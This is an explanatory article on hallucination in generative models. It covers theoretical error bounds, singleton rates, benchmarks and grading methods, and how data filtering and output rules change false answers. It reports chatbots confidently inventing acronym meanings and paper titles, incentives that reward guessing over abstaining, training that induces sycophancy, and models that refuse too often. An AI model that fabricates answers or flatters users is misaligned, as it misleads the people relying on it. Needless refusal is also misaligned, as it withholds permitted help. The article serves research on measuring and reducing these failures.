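# How training-data filtering and output rules affect hallucination in generative models

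## Why generative models make things up

Generative models learn statistical patterns from large collections of text or images and use them to produce new text or images. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. In an image model, it is content that contradicts the request or reality. Developers address the problem mainly by filtering the data a model learns from and setting rules for what it may output.

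In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude named an investment fund supposedly traded in New York, and DeepSeek replied "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong (an illustration in the article gives "Production Guild of Great Britain"), and none abstained, meaning admitted to not knowing. The wrong answers can also change between runs. When Claude was asked the same question in Horokh and Rizzo's *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (2026), it answered "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which does not exist. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a popular chatbot gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all of them wrong.

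Researchers define hallucination differently. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, exclude errors that a model copies from its training data, such as "The Earth is flat". Someone who filters data has reason to count both kinds of error, but deleting false documents can reduce only the copied ones. Models also make things up when every document they learned from is true.

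### From training text to answer

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of documents. Multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence, so the model also defines a probability distribution over complete statements. Some image models work the same way, using images cut into tokens.

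Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically questions with the kind of answer the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, people or an automatic grader score them, and training raises the probability of answers that score well. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* warns that training on human scores also induces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. In the last stage, generation, the finished model receives a question, often with instructions from whoever runs the service, and produces an answer one token at a time.

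Training-data filtering means removing, keeping or reweighting documents before pretraining, or examples before fine-tuning. An output rule is any restriction on what the model may say, and developers can apply one at several later points. They can train the model to follow it through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, or write it into the model's instructions. They can also have software block certain tokens during generation, or check the finished answer before a user sees it.

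### Generating a statement and judging one

A model trained only on true text can still produce false text. Kalai and colleagues explain why by comparing two tasks, generating a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. Judging seems easier because it involves one yes-or-no question at a time, while generating requires avoiding every possible error. They prove that any pretrained model can be used to judge validity, and that if it judges badly, it must also generate badly.

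The construction goes as follows. Take all the plausible statements of some kind and divide them into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E. An honest "I don't know" belongs to V. Assume that the training text contains only valid statements. Now set up a test, "Is it valid?", in which half the items are valid statements, each as frequent as in the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. To make the language model take this test, look up the probability it assigns to each item. If that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, label the item valid; otherwise label it an error. The theorem is then

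err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

with these symbols:

- err is the probability that a statement generated by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model mislabels when it serves as the judge ("iiv" abbreviates "is it valid").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and of errors. Their ratio is small wherever a question has few right answers and many wrong ones.
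- δ is a gap in calibration. Let T be the set of statements to which the model gives more than 1/|E|. Then δ is the difference, ignoring its sign, between the total probability of T under the model and its total probability in the training distribution.

The factor of two follows from looking at the judge's two kinds of mistake. An error that the judge accepts as valid makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, because the errors share half of it equally, but the model generates that error with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Valid statements that the judge rejects carry some share of the training distribution, and a calibrated model must put roughly the same total probability below the threshold. The valid statements there can hold very little of that probability, since there are at most |V| of them and each has at most 1/|E|, so the rest falls on errors.

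Suppose, for example, that a model's training data doesn't include a certain person's date of birth, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the true one, and is wrong on exactly half of the test. No statement lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.73%. If the model had memorised the date, err_iiv would be zero and the theorem would not imply any errors.

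Models fail to distinguish correct from incorrect text for different reasons. Spelling follows patterns that a good model learns, so pretrained models rarely misspell. Sometimes the type of model is unsuited to the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of old trigram models, which predicted each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so a trigram model will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text it has learned from. Current models have similar trouble counting letters because they process tokens rather than letters. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a better model would not help.

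The strength of the bound depends on δ. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often they are true or occur in the data, just as it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. δ measures how far the model is from a weak form of calibration, at one threshold only, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. If the total probability of the statements in T were too high or too low, scaling their probabilities by a common factor would improve the model's predictions, and training that optimizes those predictions should correct the error.

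The theorem therefore applies fully to freshly pretrained models but much less to finished products. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors. It escapes the bound because δ, the miscalibration term, is very large, but it would be useless. Kalai and colleagues expect a well-aligned model to be poorly calibrated in this sense, since it should not reproduce guesses at their natural frequency. Later training can remove many of these guesses, but models are usually scored by accuracy, which rewards guessing over abstaining and so makes the guesses harder to remove.

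### Facts that appear only once

For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, a model's minimum error rate can be predicted from the training data. The singleton rate is the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If it is 20% for birthdays, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Singletons, the facts that appear exactly once in the training data, help predict a model's errors because they provide an estimate of what it did not see. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of observations that have occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, roughly a fifth of future sightings should be of species not yet on the list. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes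 hallucinations* then treats a date absent from the training data as if it were drawn at random after training, since the model's output cannot depend on it. On such dates the judge does no better than a coin flip, and doubling its 50% error rate gives an error rate near 100% for the model.

With all its terms, the result is that, with probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

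where sr is the singleton rate, min|E| the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N the number of training examples. For birthdays the second term is 2/364, about half a percentage point. The third depends heavily on the size of the data. At a hundred million examples it is about 1.5 points, so a singleton rate of 20% gives a floor of roughly 18% for a calibrated model. At one million it is nearly 12 points and the guarantee is weak. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate stays close to the singleton rate, which means that a much higher floor cannot be proved under the same assumptions.

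Those assumptions are strong. Each question has one correct answer, drawn uniformly at random and independently of all the others, and there is only one way to write it. The training text is free of errors, and the questions the model later faces come from the same distribution as those in training. Real corpora meet none of these conditions exactly. Kalai and colleagues expect several of the departures to raise the error rate, such as when the corpus contains falsehoods or a fact can be phrased in many ways. I think a lack of independence would lower it, because a model can use related facts to infer an answer it never saw.

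The singleton rate does not explain every fabrication. It is consistent with models rarely making mistakes about country capitals, which all appear many times in training data. But books and articles are also mentioned repeatedly, on web pages, in CVs and in other people's reference lists, and invented references have still been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues attribute these to the model's form, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

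Removing errors from the training text and adding many examples in which the right response is "I don't know" would not be enough to stop a model from making things up. The theorem already assumes error-free text in which each question has a fixed frequency of answers and of "I don't know" responses. A calibrated model reproduces those frequencies. In the supplement's construction, it abstains on an unseen birthday exactly as often as "I don't know" appears in the text for that question, and spreads the remaining probability over all the dates. It also abstains at the text's rate on birthdays it has memorised, so it gives fewer correct answers. An "I don't know" in a document reflects what its writer didn't know. To abstain in the right places, a model needs examples matched to the gaps in its own knowledge, which a general corpus does not contain.

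Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by building datasets with chosen singleton rates. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts (actor, co-star, film, director, genre, year). As the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which may be why the share of false statements stopped at half. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide and did not check it term by term. Language models fine-tuned on synthetic biographies also hallucinated less when fewer of the biographies were singletons.

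They then deliberately disturbed the calibration of a small model, T5-small, by repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in fine-tuning. The share of false statements fell by roughly 40%, but accuracy on direct questions stayed flat, while it kept improving in the run without repetition. In two GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8% to 10%. The experiments support the direction of the theory well, though only on small models and artificial facts. The repetition method looks much less dependable. Kalai and Vempala, who devised the theory, reviewed the paper for the journal. Any filter that changes how often facts recur will also change the singleton rate.

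### Avoiding falsehood and covering the truth

Kalavasis and colleagues point out that a model whose only output was "I am a language model" would never hallucinate. But a useful model has to cover a wide range of true statements, and researchers in a separate line of theory study how wide that range can be if the model must never state a false one.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, model this as a game. A "language" is an infinite set of valid strings, which can be thought of as the true statements. An adversary secretly picks one language from a known, possibly infinite list and reveals its strings one by one. After each, the algorithm must output a new string, without being told whether its outputs are valid. It succeeds if all its outputs are valid from some point on. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable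 list, even though identifying the adversary's language is often impossible.

To avoid invalid strings, the algorithm gives up breadth. Suppose there are two candidate languages, one containing all strings and the other only strings of even length. As long as every example has even length, the safe choice is to output even-length strings, which are valid in both languages. A single odd-length example rules out the narrower language. With infinitely many candidates, however, there may always be a narrower one that still fits the examples, and an algorithm that always makes the safe choice keeps switching to narrower candidates. Its early output is too broad and includes strings outside the true language. Later it produces only valid strings, but from an ever smaller part of the language.

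Kalavasis and colleagues showed that this is not limited to one algorithm. Their result applies to every list of languages for which no method can eventually identify the true one from examples, which includes most lists of interest. For such a list, no model that generates token by token can both stop producing invalid strings and cover all the valid ones. This holds even if the model may miss finitely many valid strings, provided that its set of possible outputs eventually stops changing. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) showed that the conflict also arises under all the formal definitions of breadth that earlier work had considered.

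Because full coverage is so demanding, later work has asked how much partial coverage is possible. If the strings stand in a fixed order, a generator that eventually makes no errors can always cover half of the language. The other half can be out of reach because the rules of the game let the adversary claim about half of the strings first. Good average coverage can still hide gaps. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) measured coverage region by region and found lists for which every eventually valid generator leaves arbitrarily large, nearly empty regions. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) determined the best achievable local coverage. For strings arranged along a line, one generator can reach the optimum for every candidate language at once, though for some languages that optimum is zero. With two or more dimensions,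 the generator that is best for one possible true language may have to be worse for another, so a designer must decide which to favour.

Tolerating some errors does not reliably restore coverage. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) allow the generator to keep making errors forever at a limited rate. It can then succeed on some collections of languages that it could not handle before, all of them too large to list. For other collections, the output covers a vanishing share of the true language no matter how many errors the generator is allowed to make.

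Negative examples are strings marked as *not* belonging to the language. In the small case above, one odd string marked as invalid rules out the larger candidate, which no number of even strings could do. Kalavasis and colleagues show that with both positive and negative examples, validity and full breadth are compatible for every countable list. They take this as support for feedback after pretraining, where people or graders mark outputs as wrong. A filter, by contrast, only chooses among positive examples, so deleting a false document gives the model no information that the claim was false.

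These theorems concern infinite languages and unlimited computation, and mostly describe what happens eventually, so they don't predict an error rate for a real model. Kalavasis and colleagues themselves take experiments on small models as a sign that models can balance validity and breadth in practice, though imperfectly.

### A default of declining

Finished chatbots often abstain from answering, so training after pretraining must create a mechanism for abstaining. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of that mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The researchers traced how internal "features", patterns of activity they could match to concepts, affected one another as the model produced an answer.

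In a result Anthropic calls counter-intuitive, the model declines to answer questions unless something suppresses that tendency. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks something, and it pushes the model towards saying that it lacks the information. When the question is about somebody well known, features for familiar entities become active and suppress that default. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model answered, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess.

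The same thing can happen without any tampering. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to weakly activate the "known answer" features, although the model apparently had no paper to associate with it. This turned off the default, and the model produced an answer that was plausible for a researcher in that field. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any suppression, when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, who is less well known.

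In this mechanism, the signal that permits an answer depends on how familiar the model is with a name, so it can permit an answer even when the model doesn't know the relevant fact. If this mechanism is right, a filter that removed most of the facts about a person but left the name in many documents could lead the model to make up answers about that person. Anthropic's experiments did not test this prediction.

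The account is also incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features during the Jordan question was not enough to make the model decline to answer, and the interventions that did work had to be much stronger than naturally occurring activity. Anthropic estimates that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

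## Measuring false answers, abstentions and accuracy

To find out whether a filter or an output rule reduces hallucination, a developer needs to ask the model the same questions with and without the change and grade the responses in the same way. The grades have to separate abstentions from right and wrong answers, because a model that stops making false statements may have learned the correct answers or may just have stopped answering.

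### Four grades and three measures

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) grades responses as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The benchmark consists of short, difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, which models have to answer from memory. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but lacks the decimal, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the grade is "not attempted". A reply that admits ignorance and then adds a few guesses gets the same grade, even if one of the guesses is right.

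The grade "not attempted" covers both refusals and abstentions, so a model that declines because a rule forbids the answer gets the same grade as one that declines because it doesn't know the answer. Anyone testing an output rule should count the two separately. The test should also include questions the model is allowed to answer, because otherwise a model that refuses too often can appear successful, as happens in some benchmarks for unlearning (further training meant to remove particular knowledge).

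Jackson and colleagues calculate three measures from the numbers of correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and unattempted (a) responses:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model failed to get right. It is the share of these on which the model made a false statement instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. It is easily mistaken for the share of all questions that the model gets wrong, or the share of its answers that are false.

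Suppose three invented models each answer 100 questions, with no partial answers:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50% | 90% | 5 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40% | 17% | 30 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 90 | 5% | 5% | 0 |

A has the highest accuracy, B the highest net score and C the lowest hallucination rate. C's rate is low because it rarely answers. When it answers, it is wrong half the time, slightly more often than A. A model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and the same net score as C.

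Data filtering changes what a model knows, which can also move the hallucination rate in a misleading way. If a filter removes the knowledge behind 20 of B's correct answers and B abstains on those questions instead, B still gives ten wrong answers. But its hallucination rate falls from 17% to 12.5%, because 80 responses are now not correct, up from 60. Conversely, if A learned enough to answer 80 questions correctly and got 18 of the other 20 wrong, it would make fewer than half as many false statements as before, but its rate would still be 90%.

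Something similar has happened with real models. In the first AA-Omniscience results, OpenAI's GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. Its successor GPT-5.5 reached 57% and 86%, according to BB.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026). The hallucination rate rose, but the share of all questions answered wrongly fell to about 37%. Developers should therefore record all four counts, so that they can calculate any of the measures later and compare interventions on the same terms.

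### The current scores

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the live results page of Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, has different leaders for different measures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, is first in both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The difference between these figures implies that it gets about 12% of the questions wrong, which leaves about 9% for partial answers and abstentions. This puts its hallucination rate near 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding. The most accurate model in this test therefore misses only about 21% of the questions, counting partial answers and abstentions, but it gives a false answer to more than half of those.

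Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so it answers at most about four questions in a hundred incorrectly. Its accuracy is at most roughly 66%, because a higher accuracy would put its net score among the three highest, which start at 64, and it is not one of them. Someone who can't check answers might still reasonably prefer it to Claude Fable 5.2.

LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), ranks third on hallucination rate, at 8%. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises with model size, so this model probably answers few questions correctly and declines most of the rest, much like the invented model C. They found no such regular relationship between size and hallucination rate.

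Scores were far lower when the benchmark came out in November 2025. Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, had 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have come fourth, though even the most cautious model they tested attempted 42% of the questions.

The old and new scores are not directly comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published, and added new ones. Most models score lower as a result. Version 1.1 also uses a different model as the grader. Part of the new version is public, which helps anyone who wants to take a baseline. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that net scores on the public and private questions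 differed by only 0.2 points on average, with a correlation of 0.991. Jackson and colleagues warned that the original public set was too small for conclusions about a single field such as law, which matters if the filter under test removes data from only one field.

The company's Intelligence Index, which ranks models overall, weights accuracy on this benchmark at 10% and non-hallucination (100% minus the hallucination rate) at 5%. Out of these 15 points, B would get 8.2, A 5.5 and C 5.2. A model that always abstained would get 5.

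### Stating the penalty in the question

The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one. More generally, an evaluator can award one point for a correct answer, none for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer. If a model is right with probability p, answering earns it p − L(1 − p) points on average, which is better than abstaining only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Without a penalty, guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right.

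The choice of L can also change the ranking. Of the three invented models, A scores best when L is below about 0.29, and B scores best from there up to 4. Above 4, even B scores lower than a model that never answers. The right value of L depends on what the model is used for. Kalai and colleagues give the example that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

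They propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. Penalties for wrong answers are common in school exams, but people who evaluate language models have usually applied them after the model has answered, when it can no longer take them into account. Most evaluations have no penalty. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave any credit for "I don't know", and even there an answer containing factual errors could score higher. One example of an open rubric is a prompt from *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) that gives one point for a correct solution to a maths problem, zero for "I don't know" and −100 for a wrong solution, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 99% confident.

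Instructions about when to guess can greatly change how often a model gives false answers. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. Without a stated rubric, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini was more accurate, with 20.6% correct, but it answered 76.8% wrongly. When told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini's accuracy by rising to 21.8% correct, but its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. Such an instruction is itself an output rule, so a developer who changes the prompt's wording between two tests of a data filter can't tell whether the filter or the prompt caused a difference in the results.

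In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues used the same questions to see which kind of scoring would lead a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method was a consistency check, in which a model answers each question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the user the first answer; otherwise, it abstains. The table gives the results without and with the check. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

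| Model | Accuracy, no rubric stated | Wrong answers, no rubric stated | Accuracy, rubric states no penalty | Net score, rubric states L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% | 14 → 17 |

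When no rubric was stated, the check eliminated between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers but also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With open rubrics, the check improved all four models' results, whether or not there was a penalty.

The reversal at zero penalty is less impressive than it looks, because the check worked differently there. The models were told never to abstain, so the check picked the better of the two answers, which raised scores by only one or two points. When wrong answers lost a point, the check helped even if the model wasn't told about the penalty, raising Gemini 3 Pro's net score from 43 to 52. Much of the change in incentive therefore comes from penalising errors at all. Stating the penalty lets a model show its full knowledge when wrong answers aren't penalised and abstain more when they are.

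Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions without a rubric are closer to ordinary use, because people who use chatbots rarely say how confident an answer has to be. Sorting answers into correct, wrong and abstaining also leaves no proper category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess...".

### Do models respond to the penalty?

An open rubric is a valid measure only if models can adjust to it. In the SimpleQA experiment, the four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but still far too rarely. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check and would have done better by never answering.

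Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed how often they abstained when the stated penalty for a wrong answer varied from 0.1 to 100. Even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the models answered almost everything. The researchers then asked each model for its confidence and counted the response as an abstention whenever that confidence was below L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty. At penalties of 10 and above, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled to the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models in the comparison improved, although none reached zero, the score for always abstaining.

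A model can also abstain often because the prompt mentions abstaining, without adjusting to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with Kalai and colleagues' wording. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, however, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

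Moon also checked whether the models were merely unsure how likely they were to be correct. In a separate test, the prompt stated the probability that a given answer was correct, so the models only had to compare it with the threshold. They still barely responded to the threshold. Larger models may be better at this, which would fit Kalai and colleagues' results, but Wang and colleagues' results for commercial models suggest that size isn't the whole explanation.

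An external threshold also needs care. Moon converted the models' self-assessments into probabilities using questions with known answers. When those questions came from the same test, the external threshold of 50% clearly beat the "I abstain" line. When Moon fitted the conversion on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, at 75% the external threshold did worse than the line.

A high abstention rate is weak evidence that an output rule works as intended. A rule that makes a model decline at random also lowers the number of false statements, but it removes correct answers in the same proportion. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether that rate changes with the stated threshold, and which questions the model still answers.

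### Grading long answers claim by claim

A single grade doesn't suit a biography or a report, which may contain dozens of true statements and a few false ones. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes the approach most graders of long answers use, which is to split the answer into separate claims, search for evidence on each, decide whether the evidence supports it, and combine the verdicts into a score.

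*DecMetrics* (2025) points out the problem that the score depends on how finely graders split the text. Take the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes in chemistry." Its only mistake is saying that both prizes were for chemistry, when one was for physics. A grader might split it into four claims: that Curie was born in Warsaw, was born in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes, and won both in chemistry. Three are true, so the score is 75%. Another grader might split it into two claims, one about her birth and one about her prizes, and score it 50%. Neither grader is mistaken, but scores from different splitting methods are not comparable.

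*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes several revisions to claim-by-claim grading. SAFE extended it beyond biographies, the original subject of the earlier FActScore. SAFE rewrites vague claims so that they make sense on their own, and discards claims that are irrelevant to the question. Critics found that this last step also discarded many claims that could have been checked. Their alternative, VeriScore, extracts only checkable claims and uses the neighbouring sentences as context, which makes the rewriting unnecessary. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) cites work showing that the verdict on a claim can also depend on which source of facts the grader receives.

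Language models seem to split answers into claims quite faithfully. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers compared 410 extracted claims with the 15 answers they came from. Only one claim misrepresented its answer, and another 13 were accurate but hard to understand out of context.

A model can raise its share of supported claims by leaving things out, just as it can lower its hallucination rate. An answer of one true sentence scores 100%. If an output rule makes answers shorter, evaluators should therefore report the number of supported claims alongside their share. When the complete answer is a known list, a grader can also count what is missing. *ListQA* (2026) uses a judge model to compare each item in a response with the correct list, and both false and omitted items lower the score. The judge agreed with human graders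 on 92.8% of 3,313 items and was slightly stricter than they were.

### Errors made by automatic graders

Grading thousands of responses by hand is slow, so most evaluators have a language model compare each response with a reference answer. This works better than simple text matching. Moon checked both methods on 240 replies, using labels from blind grading. The main judge model agreed with 97.1% of the labels, compared with 83.8% for a program that looked for the reference answer and for phrases of abstention.

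Agreement is often lower, and the direction of the errors varies. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a judge model with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge and the humans agreed on 88.3% of the answers. In nearly all the other cases, the judge rejected an answer that the humans had accepted, often because it was correct but not specific enough. GPT-4o's error rate was 37.9% according to the judge and 28.0% according to the humans. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge's mistakes were mostly too lenient. It agreed with two human graders on 89.5% and 87.0% of the criteria, while the graders agreed with each other on 94.5%.

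Two judge models can err in opposite directions on the same material. For *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark, a linguist reviewed the errors of two judges. Among the errors that affected whether an answer passed, one judge underrated the answer in 64% of cases, and the other overrated it in 77%. No standard correction exists for such errors, so developers have to measure the errors of the judge they use.

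Using several judges helps only where they make different mistakes. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. They rejected about 5% of answers that humans had labelled simply correct, but 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) traces this kind of error to the reference answers. If a correct answer is missing from them, every judge that relies on them tends to give it a low score, and averaging the judges' scores doesn't help. Without references, however, judges tend to accept too many wrong answers.

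Small grading errors have a large effect on an accurate model's hallucination rate because the denominator contains so few responses. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, had 12 answers per hundred questions graded wrong and a hallucination rate of 57%. If the grader had wrongly failed 5% of the model's correct answers, about four of those 12 would actually be right, and the rate would be about 47%. Nobody has reported how often the grader makes this error on this benchmark. Jackson and colleagues say only that they chose their original grader because it matched human grading better than three alternatives.

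When a grader scores a model before and after a change, its errors partly cancel out if the two sets of responses are similar in form. But filters and rules often change the form of the answers too. The grader in *Beyond Case Law*, for example, failed underspecified answers. Such a grader would count more hallucinations after a rule made a model's answers shorter, even if the model said nothing false. To detect this, a developer can have people grade a random sample of responses from both versions without knowing which version produced them.

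Human graders can also notice faults that short reference answers don't cover. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers at the British charity Full Fact graded chatbots' answers to 22 questions they had asked every day for ten weeks. None of the chatbots repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases the answers also changed between days, which a baseline taken on a single day would have missed.

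## Choosing which documents to keep for pretraining

Most pretraining text comes from crawls of the web, and developers discard most of what they collect. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied five common filters to the same random sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages:

| Filter | Documents that pass | Share of the text left |
|---|---|---|
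| Stop words | Those with at least two common English words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Those without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Language | Those that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Those that pass all of these rules and some similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Those left from RefinedWeb after removing duplicates and selecting with a quality classifier | 2.1% |

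A quality classifier is a small model that scores documents by how much they resemble examples labelled as good. To select web pages for Microsoft's Phi-4, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues used a language model to produce about a million labels, trained small classifiers on them, and kept only the small fraction of pages that scored highest (*Phi-4 Technical Report*, 2024). Selection for educational value works the same way, but the labels rate how much a page teaches. Quality classifiers can skew the choice of subjects. Phi-4's classifiers favoured pages with scientific and technical keywords, so Abdin and colleagues built a separate pipeline for subjects such as art, history and travel.

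None of these filters checks whether a document is true. They can keep a well-written page with a wrong date and delete an untidy club newsletter that has the only correct one. Deleting a document can remove a false claim, remove a true fact that appears nowhere else, or reduce the number of times a fact is repeated. A single deletion can do all three, and some of these changes can reduce hallucination while others increase it.

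### A worked example

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 mentions of birthdays, all of them correct. It mentions 2,000 people once and another 2,000 people four times each. The singleton rate is a share of mentions rather than people, so it is 2,000 out of 10,000, or 20%. Now suppose that for half of the people with four mentions, all four come from copies of one page. Removing the duplicates leaves one mention for each of those 1,000 people. Of the 7,000 remaining mentions, 3,000 are singletons, or about 43%.

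| Change to the corpus | Mentions | People covered | Singleton rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 4,000 | 20% |
| Remove the copies | 7,000 | 4,000 | 43% |
| Delete the original singletons | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0% |
| Write each original singleton out twice | 12,000 | 4,000 | 0% |

Removing duplicates would not necessarily more than double the model's errors. The theorem that links singletons to errors assumes that every mention is an independent sample, but four copies of a page are only one sample, and the extra copies add no information about how many facts are missing. The original rate of 20% was too low because it counted each copy separately. The example is also far too small for the theorem to guarantee anything, because at 10,000 mentions the theorem's correction for sample size is about 90 percentage points.

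Deleting the 2,000 singletons brings the rate down to zero, but the model can then learn at most 2,000 birthdays instead of 4,000. If users ask about people as often as the original corpus mentioned them, a fifth of their questions will be about birthdays the model never saw, and it will get nearly all of these wrong unless it abstains. These errors don't contradict the theorem, because it covers only questions that follow the same distribution as the training data, and the filtered data no longer include these people.

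Duplicating each singleton also lowers the singleton rate to zero, without removing anyone from the corpus. But it adds no new information, so it can reduce errors only if repetition helps the model learn a fact or makes it less likely to guess. Finding out whether either happens requires experiments.

### False documents

Models can learn falsehoods from their training data. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough documents naming Copenhagen as the capital of France would learn the wrong capital. The damage a false claim does should depend on how often it appears in the data compared with the truth, since pretraining trains a model to reproduce the frequencies in its data.

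To estimate this ratio, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for documents with keywords from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. They had GPT-5 mini judge whether each document supported or refuted the correct answer. Most documents did neither. On average, there were 2.80 supporting documents and 0.23 refuting ones in medical genetics, 2.03 and 0.14 in astronomy, and 5.89 and none in world religions.

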